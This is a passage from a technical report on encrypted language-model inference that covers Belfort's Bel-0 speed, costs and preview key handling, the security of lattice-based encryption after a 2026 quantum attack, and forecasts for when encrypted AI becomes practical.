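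Cerium is a better comparison because its developers ran a model of the same size on the same eight GPUs at the same security level. Bel-0 produces its first token in about a ninth of the time Cerium takes to read a prompt. That advantage would be smaller if the 4.8 seconds refer to a prompt well below the 128-token limit. Bel-0 also writes answers, which Cerium does not.

Bel-0's answers stay close to those of the unencrypted model. Faisal reports that in a test with 1,000 prompts and 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different next token in 0.028% of cases. That is about 85 tokens, so at most about one answer in twelve contained a different token. A different token isn't necessarily worse, but it can change the rest of the answer.

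The magazine WIRED tried the preview and got some wrong answers, for example about restaurants in a Brooklyn neighbourhood, according to 4Nieuws' *Belfort AI* (2026). Given the test results, the encryption is unlikely to have caused these errors. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 that often gets such facts wrong without encryption.

Belfort's Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, about 95 words, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513 tokens. Belfort chose these limits to keep the encrypted cache small, because the cache has to stay in GPU memory and each additional token slows all later ones. Raising them would require splitting the prompt and cache over several ciphertexts, making attention work across them, and readjusting the precision of the algorithms. Bel-0 also doesn't retain earlier exchanges, because a follow-up question would have to include the previous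 conversation in encrypted form.

Belfort recommends Bel-0 for work that can run overnight, such as classifying documents, extracting fields or summarising records. Bel-0 is fast enough for this, but the document and instructions must together fit within its 95-word prompt limit, and a text that short rarely needs a summary.

According to 4Nieuws, WIRED found that all users of the preview share one secret key, which is stored on Belfort's own server, so the company could in principle decrypt their conversations. Belfort set it up this way for convenience. Generating a new set of keys takes about an hour, and uploading the 45 GB of evaluation keys takes the user another two hours at 50 megabits per second. A company that used the system regularly would do this once, but few people would do it to try out a chatbot.

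Belfort's public statements do not always distinguish the preview from the intended design. De Poorter writes that only the user holds the key, which describes the intended design and not the preview. Belfort's chat page invites visitors to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud" and suggests questions about lab results and family history, but it also warns them not to submit real sensitive data. The Belgian newspaper De Tijd wrote that users could be certain nobody was reading their data, but 4Nieuws pointed out that this was not yet true of the preview.

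Belfort offers no proof that the server ran the computation correctly, and points out that conventional AI services don't either. That comparison is fair for wrong answers, but a client of an encrypted service could also lose its decryption key to a server that sends malformed answers, a risk that clients of conventional services don't face because they have no such key.

Users can already get private answers from Llama 3.1 8B without Bel-0. The model's weights are public and fit on a good laptop, where it runs faster and the data stay on the machine. WIRED also recommends local models as an alternative that works today. Bel-0 is more interesting as evidence that users could get private answers from models that are too large for their hardware or whose owners won't release them.

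### What a million tokens cost

At 1.7 tokens per second, Bel-0 takes 163 hours, or almost seven days, to generate a million tokens. The system runs on eight B200 GPUs, so this uses about 1,300 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, but at $4 per hour for each B200, a million tokens would cost about $5,200.

Faisal gives 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the same model hosted without encryption, or about 18 cents per million. Bel-0 would then cost about 29,000 times as much. Yet WIRED reported that it was about 70 times slower and more than 600 times as expensive, and Belfort's own estimate for a future version implies a factor of 2,000. These figures compare different things:

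| Encrypted model | Unencrypted model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Bel-0 writing for one user | An ordinary model writing for one user | about 70 in time |
| Bel-0, as WIRED reported | An ordinary model | more than 600 in money |
| Several users sharing one B200 (Belfort's estimate, 2,800 tokens per dollar) | The hosted model (5.6 million tokens per dollar) | 2,000 in money |
| Bel-0 for one user, at $4 per GPU-hour (191 tokens per dollar) | The hosted model (5.6 million tokens per dollar) | about 29,000 in money |

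The ratio of 70 compares how long one user waits. This comparison favors the encrypted model, because an ordinary GPU generating text for a single user spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and does little arithmetic. The gap is wider for reading a prompt, which uses the GPU more efficiently. *Cerium* reports 0.02 seconds for an unencrypted Llama prompt on one B200, while Bel-0 takes 4.8 seconds, about 240 times as long, on eight times as many GPUs.

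WIRED's cost factor of more than 600 is harder to reconstruct. It may combine the slower speed with the number of GPUs. 4Nieuws quotes rounded speeds from WIRED of about 140 words per second for an ordinary model and two for Bel-0, a factor of 70. Multiplying by eight for the eight GPUs used instead of one gives 560. Using 1.7 instead of two for Bel-0's speed gives a result closer to 660. Faisal attributes the factor of 600 to Belfort and supports it with the two token prices, but those differ by a factor of 2,000.

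Most of the remaining difference comes from batching. A provider runs many users' prompts through the model together, so the GPU fetches each weight once for all of them. At $4 per hour, a price of 5.6 million tokens per dollar implies about 6,200 tokens per second from one GPU, around 50 times what a single user gets. Multiplying 70 by 8 GPUs and by 50 gives 28,000, close to the ratio in the last row. The agreement is only approximate because the hosted price may include a profit or reflect a different type of GPU.

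*How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from the aistack project at the Belgian research centre imec, measured a server with the same eight B200s that Bel-0 uses. The server produced 170 tokens per second for 16 simultaneous users of GLM-5.2, a far larger open model that solved as many coding tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Without encryption, the same hardware produces 100 times as many tokens, from a much better model.

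Bel-0 handles one request at a time, so it can produce only about 57 answers of 100 tokens per hour. Belfort estimates that sharing one B200 among several users could lower the cost to $357 per million tokens (2,800 tokens per dollar), and plans to offer this in 2027. At $4 per GPU-hour, reaching that price would require each GPU to generate about 3.1 tokens per second, compared with 0.2 today. Using one GPU instead of eight would avoid some communication, but Cerium's results suggest that this saves less than a third of the GPU time, so most of the fifteenfold improvement would have to come from sharing.

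Users who encrypt their data are harder to serve together than ordinary users. They can share the model's weights, but each needs separate evaluation keys. A B200 GPU has 192 GB of memory, so four users' keys, at 45 GB each, would leave only 12 GB for everything else. Moving keys between the GPU and the main computer's memory would take time. Sharing is easier when an organisation's staff all use one key, because their data can go into the same ciphertexts. A ciphertext with 32,768 slots has room for eight of Llama's 4,096-number vectors.

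The cost per answer matters more to most customers than the cost per million tokens. A yes-or-no answer from Bel-0 takes 4.8 seconds and costs about 4 cents at $4 per GPU-hour. A 100-token answer costs about 56 cents. *Cerium* suggests uses for which delays of this size hardly matter, such as searching a legal client's files for relevant documents, checking bank transactions for money laundering, or examining a company's source code for security flaws.

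With Bel-0's prompt limit, a 500-token page would need about five requests, leaving some room for instructions in each. That comes to about 21 cents per page, which some law firms might pay. But the model would process each fifth of the page separately and miss anything that depends on the other four, which is a problem for legal documents because their clauses often refer to one another.

### Larger models, longer texts and training

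The results above are for models with at most eight billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions. It is hard to estimate how much slower those would be. Llama 3 8B has about 73 times as many parameters as BERT-base, but Cerium took only 8.5 times as long to run it on one B200. Wider layers fill the slots better, and the number of bootstraps rose only sixfold. However, two models are a weak basis for extrapolation, and larger models often have more layers, which the server must run one after another.

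Memory use grows more predictably. After compression, Cerium's encoded weights for Llama 3 8B take up 982 GB, about 61 times their original size. At the same ratio, a model with 400 billion parameters would need 49 TB. The eight GPUs in a B200 server have about 1.5 TB of memory in total, so the operator would need more than 30 servers to hold the weights, or have to keep fetching them from slower memory. Cerium already fetches Llama's weights this way on a single GPU. It avoids nearly all of the delay by loading the next layer while the current one is running, which works only as long as the computation takes longer than the loading.

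Today's strongest models also write far more than earlier ones did, because they reason at length before answering. At Bel-0's speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take 98 minutes, if the cache could hold them. A model with fifty times as many parameters would presumably be even slower, and many coding tasks involve dozens of answers that long.

Long prompts are a separate difficulty because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A prompt of 100,000 tokens involves about 600,000 times as many comparisons as one of 128. Park and colleagues handle 4,096 tokens by leaving most of them unencrypted, which suits a client asking a confidential question about a public document but not a hospital whose documents are also confidential. Encrypting all 4,096 tokens would create about 16 times as many encrypted attention scores, and attention already takes up more than half of the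 reading time in their system. *AEGIS* (2026) addresses long encrypted inputs by dividing the work among several GPUs in more than one way.

None of these systems trains a model. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because the computer also has to work backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust the weights. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If encrypted training ran at a third of Bel-0's reading speed, eight B200s would need more than 50,000 years to process that many tokens.

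Even that is optimistic. Once a server has adjusted the weights using encrypted data, the weights are encrypted too, and every matrix product becomes a product of two ciphertexts. In Park's measurements of large matrices, this took five times as long as multiplying by unencrypted weights. The server would also have to refresh the weights regularly, and training may need more than the 12 bits of precision that were enough for reading and writing.

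A developer could do most of the training on public text without encryption, and use encryption only to adapt the model to a client's confidential records. By the same arithmetic, adapting it to a million tokens of those records would take 31 hours on eight B200s with readable weights, and up to a week with encrypted ones.

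## Whether the encryption will stay secure

The fastest encrypted language models are designed for 128-bit security, and a more cautious target would make them slower. That security level is an estimate that holds only if nobody finds attacks much better than the known ones. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new line of attack, found with AI, on the kind of problem that protects these systems.

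### What 128-bit security means

A scheme has 128-bit security if every known attack takes at least as much computation as trying all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible 128-bit keys. A computer that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, defines 192-bit and 256-bit security in the same way.

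Most attacks on LWE treat it as a geometry problem. Suppose the secret is a single number s, and the client publishes 10s and 7s modulo 64, each with a small error. The possible pairs (10s, 7s) form a regular grid of points, called a lattice. If s is 3, the exact pair is (30, 21), and with errors of 1 and −1 the client publishes (31, 20). To recover s, the attacker has to find the nearest grid point. This is easy by eye in two dimensions, but CKKS lattices have tens of thousands of dimensions, where every known method takes an enormous amount of computation.

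Designers estimate how much computation many known attacks would need with a free program called the Lattice Estimator. The results are not final, because experts dispute the analysis of one attack in the program's default settings, and the program leaves out several attacks on sparse secrets. Bossuat and colleagues therefore give no parameters for sparse secrets, although many CKKS systems use them for bootstrapping. For those systems, the claim of 128-bit security depends on the designers' own analysis.

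So far the estimates have changed slowly. FHE libraries have widely used the tables from the 2018 standard by the community group HomomorphicEncryption.org, according to the group's *Security Guidelines* page. For polynomials with 2,048 coefficients, that standard allowed a modulus of 54 bits, and Bossuat and colleagues' 2024 tables allow 53 bits for the usual types of secret key.

### Why a larger margin costs speed

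In CKKS, designers usually fix the size of the errors and use secrets made of −1, 0 and 1. That leaves the modulus and the polynomial length N, also called the ring degree. A larger modulus, which provides more levels, needs longer polynomials. Bossuat and colleagues give these upper limits for the modulus, in bits, including the extra primes used for key switching:

| Polynomial length N | 128-bit security | 192-bit security | 256-bit security |
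|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 214 | 147 | 114 |
| 32,768 | 868 | 597 | 462 |
| 65,536 | 1,747 | 1,199 | 929 |
| 131,072 | 3,523 | 2,411 | 1,866 |

Cerium uses N = 65,536, and one of its bootstraps uses 924 bits. At 256-bit security, that would leave 5 bits for everything else. At 192-bit security, it would leave 275 bits, but the extra primes would have to fit within them too. If those primes took 180 bits, as in one of Bossuat and colleagues' examples, the model would have about three levels between bootstraps instead of 18.

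The designer would therefore have to double N. Bossuat and colleagues say that this more than doubles the time per operation, and the keys grow at least in proportion, so Bel-0's 45 GB of evaluation keys would become 90 GB or more. Each ciphertext would also have twice as many slots, but that mainly helps a server with a large batch of work rather than one that writes a single answer token by token.

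Other designers accept a smaller security margin in exchange for speed. Bae and colleagues multiply their matrices at a small modulus, where polynomials of 8,192 or sometimes 4,096 coefficients are long enough for 128-bit security. *Jaguar* (2026), a system for running neural networks on encrypted data, uses only 2,048 coefficients and the largest modulus that the 2018 standard allows at that length. It targets security only against classical (non-quantum) computers. Meeting the standard's 128-bit target for quantum computers would require a smaller modulus or polynomials twice as long. Systems tuned this closely would fall below their security targets if attacks improved.

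### The attack of November 2026

Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for "module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings". Such a ring consists of polynomials with n coefficients, of the kind that CKKS uses. A module lattice of rank k contains lists of k such polynomials.

These lattices have a symmetry that unstructured lattices lack. Multiplying a point by X shifts its coefficients one place to the right and moves the last one to the front with its sign flipped, and the result is always another point of the lattice. With n = 4, for example, a lattice that contains (1, 2, 0, 5) must also contain (−5, 1, 2, 0). *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the most practical attacks had essentially ignored this symmetry.

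CIRG, the group of cryptographers that assessed the findings, gives the running time as about

n^(poly(k) log n)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If the rank stays fixed, this grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ.

The attack is nowhere near practical. CIRG considered two standards from NIST, the US standards institute: ML-KEM, which browsers use to agree on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, used for digital signatures. Attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and earlier attacks need vastly less computation than this one. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported the figure as a number of quantum bits rather than operations, which would require more atoms than the observable universe contains.

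Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers these findings meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The failure to find an attack is not proof of security, but it is some evidence because the same research did succeed in attacking structured lattices.

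Cryptographers are less sure about the long term. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), before he had seen the paper, that Ring-LWE and its higher-rank version, Module-LWE, could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, because large constants often shrink with further work. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which he points out that the computation required also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. How much the attack matters may therefore depend on whether somebody can reduce that growth. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to break.

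On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings caused some confusion that week, but they are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. FHE rests on similar mathematics to ML-KEM, one of those standards, so it is probably unaffected too.

### Why FHE may be more exposed than the standards

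CIRG's statement does not mention FHE, so what follows is inference. The attack's advantage appears as n grows. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising the rank. CKKS normally keeps the rank at 1 and raises n to 65,536 or more, which is the direction that favours the attacker. (The lattice that an attacker builds from a Ring-LWE ciphertext has a slightly higher rank, but that doesn't need to grow with n either.)

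With logarithms to base 2, n^(log n) is the same as 2 to the power (log n)². It compares with 2ⁿ as follows:

| n | n^(log n) | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| 65,536 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ |
| 131,072 | 2²⁸⁹ | 2¹³¹⁰⁷² |

These numbers show only how fast the two formulas grow, not how many steps an attack would take, because they leave out the rank and all the hidden constants. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, with n = 256, the bare formula gives 2⁶⁴, while CIRG's estimate is far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The best known attack on CKKS today takes about 2¹²⁸ steps rather than 2ⁿ, because CKKS uses a large modulus.

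The growth rates suggest that longer polynomials would add little protection. By the usual estimates, doubling the polynomial length N from 65,536 to 131,072 raises a CKKS system with a 1,700-bit modulus from 128-bit to more than 256-bit security. The same doubling raises the exponent in the new attack's formula by only 13%. An attacker on CKKS also wouldn't need the improvement Aaronson mentions, because CKKS already has the lowest possible rank.

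Even so, the attack would have to take far fewer operations before it threatened FHE. In CIRG's estimate for ML-KEM, the hidden factors multiply the exponent by more than 15. If the same were true at n = 65,536, the attack would take about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ operations, though the multiplier might well be smaller at rank 1. Ryan says the modulus and the size of the errors strongly affect whether the attack works at all, and CIRG says it covers only some versions of Ring-LWE. A larger modulus usually helps the attacker, and a CKKS modulus has more than a thousand bits, compared with 12 for ML-KEM.

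The result also removes two of the reasons behind the FHE tables. Bossuat and colleagues rate Ring-LWE as if it were plain LWE, because in 2024 nobody knew how to exploit the ring structure. They also dropped an earlier draft's separate tables for quantum attackers, since quantum computers seemed to offer only a mild advantage. The tables' limits can stay unchanged as long as the new attack needs more computing resources than the old ones, but an improved attack might require separate limits for Ring-LWE.

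FHE companies have advertised resistance to quantum computers. Zama (2026) told NIST in January that its TFHE parameters met the lowest of NIST's post-quantum security levels, and SecurityBrief reports that the company called FHE inherently quantum-resistant because it is based on lattices. The parameters may well still meet that level, but being based on lattices is no longer enough to make FHE inherently quantum-resistant, because resistance now depends on the type of lattice. Goldwasser, whose company sells homomorphic encryption, wrote on 4 December that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems, and advised choosing parameters that can withstand AI-driven advances in codebreaking. Such parameters would make FHE much slower.

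CIRG also mentions in a footnote recent classical attacks on structured lattices that are slightly subexponential, meaning that their running time grows a little more slowly than exponentially. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. CIRG doesn't give the attacks' running time. As an illustration, an attack that took 2^(n/log n) steps would need 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps at n = 65,536 instead of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, which is still far too many to carry out. These attacks deserve attention because they don't need a quantum computer, but nothing so far suggests that they beat the known methods at the sizes FHE uses.

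### Giving up the ring

Plain LWE has no symmetry for the new attack to exploit. Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on it and accept larger keys, and researchers told NPR that a relatively simple change could protect lattice-based methods. The change may be simple for a browser, which exchanges one short key per connection. It would probably be harder for an FHE server, which depends on the ring to pack thousands of values into a ciphertext and on the fast transforms the ring allows to multiply them.

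An intermediate option is to split the secret into several shorter polynomials, which raises the rank. The table compares four ways to arrange a secret of 65,536 numbers. The usual estimates rate them as equally secure because they depend only on that total.

| Secret | Values per ciphertext | Stored numbers per value | Numbers in the relinearisation key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One polynomial of 65,536 (Ring-LWE) | 32,768 | 4 | 131,000 |
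| Two polynomials of 32,768 | 16,384 | 6 | 295,000 |
| 16 polynomials of 4,096 | 2,048 | 34 | 9.5 million |
| A plain list (LWE) | 1 | 65,537 | 141 trillion |

With a 1,600-bit modulus, the key in the last row would fill 28 petabytes. The client could send a short seed from which the server regenerates the random part, but the server would still have to compute with all of it. Plain LWE is therefore impractical for a language model that uses CKKS in this way.

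A rank of two looks practical by comparison, and some TFHE systems already use higher ranks. Bossuat and colleagues list parameters for one-bit messages with three or four polynomials of 512 coefficients. Because the attack gets so much harder as the rank rises, a CKKS designer worried about quantum computers might gain more from raising the rank than from lengthening the polynomials. That advantage would shrink if someone made the attack less sensitive to rank.

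### Sharing a decrypted result

Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that a CKKS client who shares a decrypted result can give away the secret key. This is another weakness of the scheme, and it involves neither quantum computers nor rings.

The toy encryptions of 1 and 2 from earlier had a = (10, 7) and b = 18, and a = (4, 9) and b = 27. Before rounding, the client sees 17 and 34. Anyone who has the ciphertexts and learns these two values can subtract them from b, which gives

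10x + 7y = 1 and 4x + 9y = 57 (mod 64)

for the secret numbers x and y. The errors have disappeared, so ordinary elimination works. It leaves two candidates, (3, 5) and (35, 5), and another ciphertext or two would decide between them.

The toy client is safe if it shares only the rounded messages, 1 and 2. But a decrypted CKKS result still contains the error, so a client who shares all the digits shares the error too. With Ring-LWE, a single ciphertext provides N equations, so one shared result may be enough to recover the secret key. The operator is the most dangerous recipient because it already has the ciphertexts.

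The usual remedy is noise flooding, which the client does before sharing the result. Some libraries round the result or add a smaller error instead. Bossuat and colleagues note that one such library, OpenFHE, automatically adds a little noise in case somebody shares a result by accident. A chatbot's text should be fairly safe to share because turning a decrypted number into a word rounds the error away, but this protection doesn't apply to raw scores, such as a model's estimate of a patient's risk.

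Exact schemes such as TFHE are open to similar attacks if decryption sometimes fails, because a failure reveals information about the error. The remedy is to make failures extremely rare. Most of the TFHE parameter sets that Bossuat and colleagues list have a failure rate of at most 2⁻⁶⁴ per bootstrap, but one has a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰. At that rate, a program with a million bootstraps would fail about once in a million runs. Zama also offers a proof that its version of TFHE stays secure when clients share results. All these remedies assume that the server computes honestly.

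### Ciphertexts recorded today

An attacker can copy ciphertexts now and decrypt them once a better attack or a large quantum computer exists. This is easier for an FHE operator, which receives the ciphertexts directly, than for someone intercepting the traffic, who would first have to break TLS. The operator also has the client's evaluation keys, from which it could try to recover the secret key. With the secret key, it could decrypt every ciphertext the client ever made with that key.

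Older forms of TLS are in more danger than FHE because, according to CIRG, existing systems can be broken with far fewer quantum resources than the new attack requires. But the risk depends on how long the data must stay secret. Plans for a takeover may be sensitive for a few months, while a genetic test can be sensitive for a lifetime and also concerns the patient's children. A proof of correct computation, however, only has to be sound until the client has checked it.

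Clients can limit the damage from a broken key by changing keys, so that each one opens fewer records. With Bel-0, however, each change takes hours. Stronger parameters protect only new ciphertexts, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an attacker already holds.

CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. This is easy when two computers only need to agree on a key, but much harder for FHE. The server would have to compute through both layers of encryption, and all commonly used FHE schemes are based on lattices.

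## How the gap could close, and estimates of how long it will take

Encrypted computation is already practical for database lookups and nearly practical for document work that can run overnight. Live chat with a mid-sized model may become practical around 2030. The strongest models will probably take until the mid-2030s or later, and longer if the client wants proof that the operator ran the right model. These dates depend heavily on what customers will pay and how long the recent rapid progress lasts.

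### What "practical" means

Forecasts about encrypted AI often disagree because people have different uses in mind.

| Use | What a customer would need | Encrypted systems in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups and small classifiers | An answer within seconds | Lookups in everyday use, classifiers demonstrated |
| Overnight document work | A hundred ten-page documents by morning, at a few dollars each | Fast enough, but the prompt limit is too short |
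| Live chat with a mid-sized model | About 27 billion parameters, writing as fast as people read | About 12 times too slow, and expensive |
| A frontier model with long texts | Hundreds of billions of parameters, long documents and long reasoning | No demonstration |
| A frontier model with proofs | The same, with a proof for every answer | Proofs only for parts of the computation |

At Bel-0's speeds, reading a 5,000-token contract and writing a 200-token summary would take about five minutes. One server with eight GPUs could process 100 contracts in eight and a half hours, at about $2.70 each if a GPU costs $4 per hour. Some law firms would accept that speed and price, but Bel-0 limits prompts to 128 tokens, and lifting that limit would increase the time per token.

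To keep up with a typical reader, at 250 words per minute, a live chatbot needs to produce about 6 tokens per second, which is 3.5 times Bel-0's speed. A model with 27 billion parameters is 3.4 times as large as Bel-0's. If computing time grows in proportion to model size, an encrypted chatbot that size would need a speedup of about 12 times.

### What companies run today

Many people already use homomorphic encryption without knowing it. An iPhone can look up an unknown caller's number on a server without revealing the number, and Microsoft's Edge browser can check saved passwords against a list of leaked ones. These lookups need only a short calculation. To fetch the third entry of the table (4, 7, 9, 2), for example, a phone could send encryptions of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each entry by the matching ciphertext and adds the results to get an encryption of 9, without bootstrapping.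 Trivedi calls enclaves the only approach in production today, which is true of private language models but not of lookups.

Small neural networks are the next candidates. *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (Kun, 2026) describes four that Google's HEIR compiler can convert into encrypted programs. The simplest checks a credit card transaction for fraud. It takes 2 seconds on a single processor thread, 4,000 times as long as the half a millisecond it takes unencrypted. This network is small enough to fit its input into one ciphertext and to finish without bootstrapping. The others take longer: 30 seconds to check network traffic for anomalies, 5 minutes for a recommendation model, and 20 minutes to recognise a spoken keyword, which is too slow for a phone that has to respond to speech.

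Kun's colleagues ran the encrypted recommendation model on a GPU in about half a second, 600 times as fast as on one processor thread. Kun puts the remaining slowdown at a factor of 50, but he compares the encrypted model on a GPU with the unencrypted one on an ordinary processor. The factor would probably be larger if both ran on the same hardware.

Kun argues that companies should look for tasks that suit FHE as it is now. The model should be small, and both the client's data and the model should be worth protecting, since otherwise the client could run the model on its own device. The server should also not need the result. Fingerprint login doesn't qualify, because the server needs the result of the match. The server could have the client decrypt the result and report it, but an impostor would report a match regardless. The client would therefore have to prove, without revealing its key,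 that it decrypted the result correctly.

Kun's other condition is that there shouldn't be many users at once. The largest of his examples needs about 40 GB of evaluation keys per user. Storing the keys for a million users would take about 2,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, costing roughly $1 million at his price of $500 per drive. (His own total is a quarter of this, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) He estimates that moving one user's keys from disk to a GPU takes hundreds of milliseconds, as long as the encrypted calculation itself. The GPU can't serve anyone else while one user's keys fill its memory.

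Remote diagnosis of factory machines meets all these conditions. The manufacturer wants to protect its diagnostic model, and the factory doesn't want competitors to learn how much it produces. There are few factories compared with phone users, and the reports aren't urgent. Kun has heard rumours that somebody already does this but has no public evidence. He also suggests computing joint statistics for two companies, and checking faces or fingerprints for rare events such as replacing a lost security badge.

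### Faster software and newer GPUs

Better software has produced most of the recent gains. During 2026, the fastest published time for a Llama model to process a short prompt on eight B200 GPUs fell from 134 seconds to 4.8 seconds, a factor of 28.

Moving from CPUs to GPUs brought an earlier jump in speed. *EncryptedLLM* (de Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) made an encrypted version of the small language model GPT-2 run more than 200 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. But a company can make this move only once, and newer GPUs add much less. *Cerium*'s times on NVIDIA's A100, announced in 2020, and B200, announced in 2024, imply an improvement of about 23% per year.

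NVIDIA's priorities may also diverge from what FHE needs. Daksha and colleagues note that the B200's generation dropped native support for 32-bit whole numbers from its general-purpose cores. The harm seems limited so far, since Cerium still runs 1.5 times as fast on a B200 as on the older H100.

It is uncertain how much more software can improve. The best bootstrapping routines are already close to the limit set by the GPU's memory, so large gains require algorithms that move less data. Bel-0's jump suggests that some such algorithms were still undiscovered in 2026, but it gives little indication of how many remain.

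### Chips built for FHE

A dedicated chip can include circuits for remainders and transforms, with enough fast memory nearby to hold ciphertexts and keys. In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA began paying several teams to design such chips under a programme called DPRIVE. The Intel team demonstrated a chip called Heracles in early 2026 and reported that it ran basic FHE operations up to about 5,000 times as fast as an Intel server processor.

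That figure overstates how much a chip would speed up Bel-0, because Bel-0 already runs on GPUs, which are hundreds of times as fast as a processor thread at this work. The comparison also covers only single operations. A chip that multiplies ciphertexts 5,000 times as fast may still have to wait for a large model's weights and evaluation keys from memory.

Several companies are developing chips for sale. Kun names Niobium, Cornami and Optalysys as hardware partners whose products HEIR will support. Niobium already offers a hosted service, for which one outside developer has prepared *fhe-llm-demo*, a model with a vocabulary of 65 tokens that has memorised the answers to 20 questions. The demo encrypts both the weights and the question, and produces the whole answer in one pass. It is a test of the tools, and its documentation does not claim that the model can answer anything else.

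The main risk for chipmakers, according to Daksha and colleagues, is that a chip takes years and millions of dollars to develop, while FHE algorithms change every few months. A chip designed around the algorithms of 2024 might perform worse than a GPU running those of 2027. Programmable chips called FPGAs avoid this problem but have little memory and run at low speeds. Kun expects GPUs and Google's AI chips to bring FHE into everyday use before anyone can install dedicated chips in large numbers.

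GPU makers could also add a small FHE circuit to their ordinary products. The circuit that Daksha and colleagues simulated roughly doubled the speed of FHE programs and would enlarge an A100 by 2.4%. An earlier proposal would have enlarged it by 26.6%, making it too big to manufacture as a single chip. Even 2.4% more area would make each chip more expensive to produce, and almost all of NVIDIA's customers run unencrypted models, so the company has little reason to add the circuit until more of them want FHE.

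Unlike faster GPUs, dedicated circuits speed up encrypted computation without speeding up ordinary computation, so the whole gain goes towards closing the gap between the two.

### Models designed for encryption

Researchers designed today's language models to run well on GPUs with unencrypted data. Faisal reports that Belfort's next model, Bel-1, will have 27 billion parameters in fewer, wider layers, which reduces bootstrapping and uses more of the slots in each ciphertext. Another option is to restrict the weights to −1, 0 and 1, so that the server can replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions of ciphertexts.

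A more radical step is to replace attention. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, use a state-space model, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. For every token, the model changes each number h in the summary to

ah + s

where a and s depend on the token. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the work, whereas with attention it roughly quadruples it.

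Processing 2,048 tokens in order would require 2,048 multiplications in a row, far more levels than a ciphertext has. But the server can combine updates before applying them. If one token changes h to 2h + 1 and the next changes h to 3h + 4, together they change h to 3(2h + 1) + 4 = 6h + 7. The server combines neighbouring tokens into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and so on, so 2,048 tokens take 11 rounds.

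Zhu and colleagues processed 2,048 encrypted tokens in 77 minutes on one A100 and in 36 minutes on four. They report that this is faster than an earlier system that kept the attention mechanism and used four GPUs. The client must stay online because the two sides use multiparty computation to calculate the nonlinear functions together. The system also assumes the server follows the protocol, and it classifies documents rather than writing text.

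All these designs require training a new model, or at least retraining an old one. A company that trains its own 27-billion-parameter model has to match the quality of ordinary models of that size, which larger developers improve every few months.

### Encrypting less

A client can also save time by encrypting only the sensitive part of a prompt, as Park and colleagues' system allows. For example, someone could send a public tax guide unencrypted and encrypt only a paragraph about their income. The operator then knows which guide the client is reading, and the client has to decide what is sensitive. That decision is easy with a tax guide but much harder with a patient's history, where an unusual job or a small town may identify the patient as surely as a name.

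The server could skip bootstrapping if the client refreshed the ciphertexts instead. In Cerium, a 128-token Llama prompt needs 5,890 refreshes, and a fresh ciphertext with enough levels is about 9 MB, so the client would have to upload roughly 50 GB. Zhu and colleagues reduce this traffic by exchanging only compact intermediate results, but any such scheme depends on the client's connection.

**Help from an enclave**

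An enclave in the operator's data centre could refresh the ciphertexts instead of the client, over a much faster connection. It would hold the client's secret key, while ordinary GPUs outside it multiplied matrices on ciphertexts. Removing bootstrapping from Cerium would by itself make Llama about 1.5 times as fast. The larger gain would come from using polynomials half as long, which the server could do because the modulus would no longer need room for bootstrapping. Every other operation would then be faster too.

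This arrangement might also help with very large models. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current enclaves are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An enclave that only refreshes ciphertexts would not need to hold the weights. But it would hold the key, so the client would again have to trust the chip's maker. The client would also still wait much longer than if the whole model ran in an enclave.

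### What people have predicted

Few people have estimated when encrypted AI will become practical, and the clearest estimate comes from Belfort, which has a commercial interest in the technology. De Poorter says Belfort will release Bel-1 in 2027, followed by dedicated hardware that should make encrypted AI cheaper than running models in-house by 2029. The company is aiming for 27 billion parameters with Bel-1 and 70 billion with its planned successor, Bel-2. It describes most of Bel-0's limits as known engineering problems rather than open research questions.

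Belfort's standard of comparison makes the 2029 target easier to reach than it sounds. A company that runs its own model often leaves its GPUs idle. At $4 per hour, a B200 generating 119 tokens per second for one person produces about 107,000 tokens per dollar if it runs constantly, but about 5,400 if it is busy 5% of the time. The 2,800 encrypted tokens per dollar that Belfort expects in 2027 would be within a factor of two of the mostly idle GPU's output, though far below that of a busy hosting company. For a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B, the company could also buy a much cheaper GPU.

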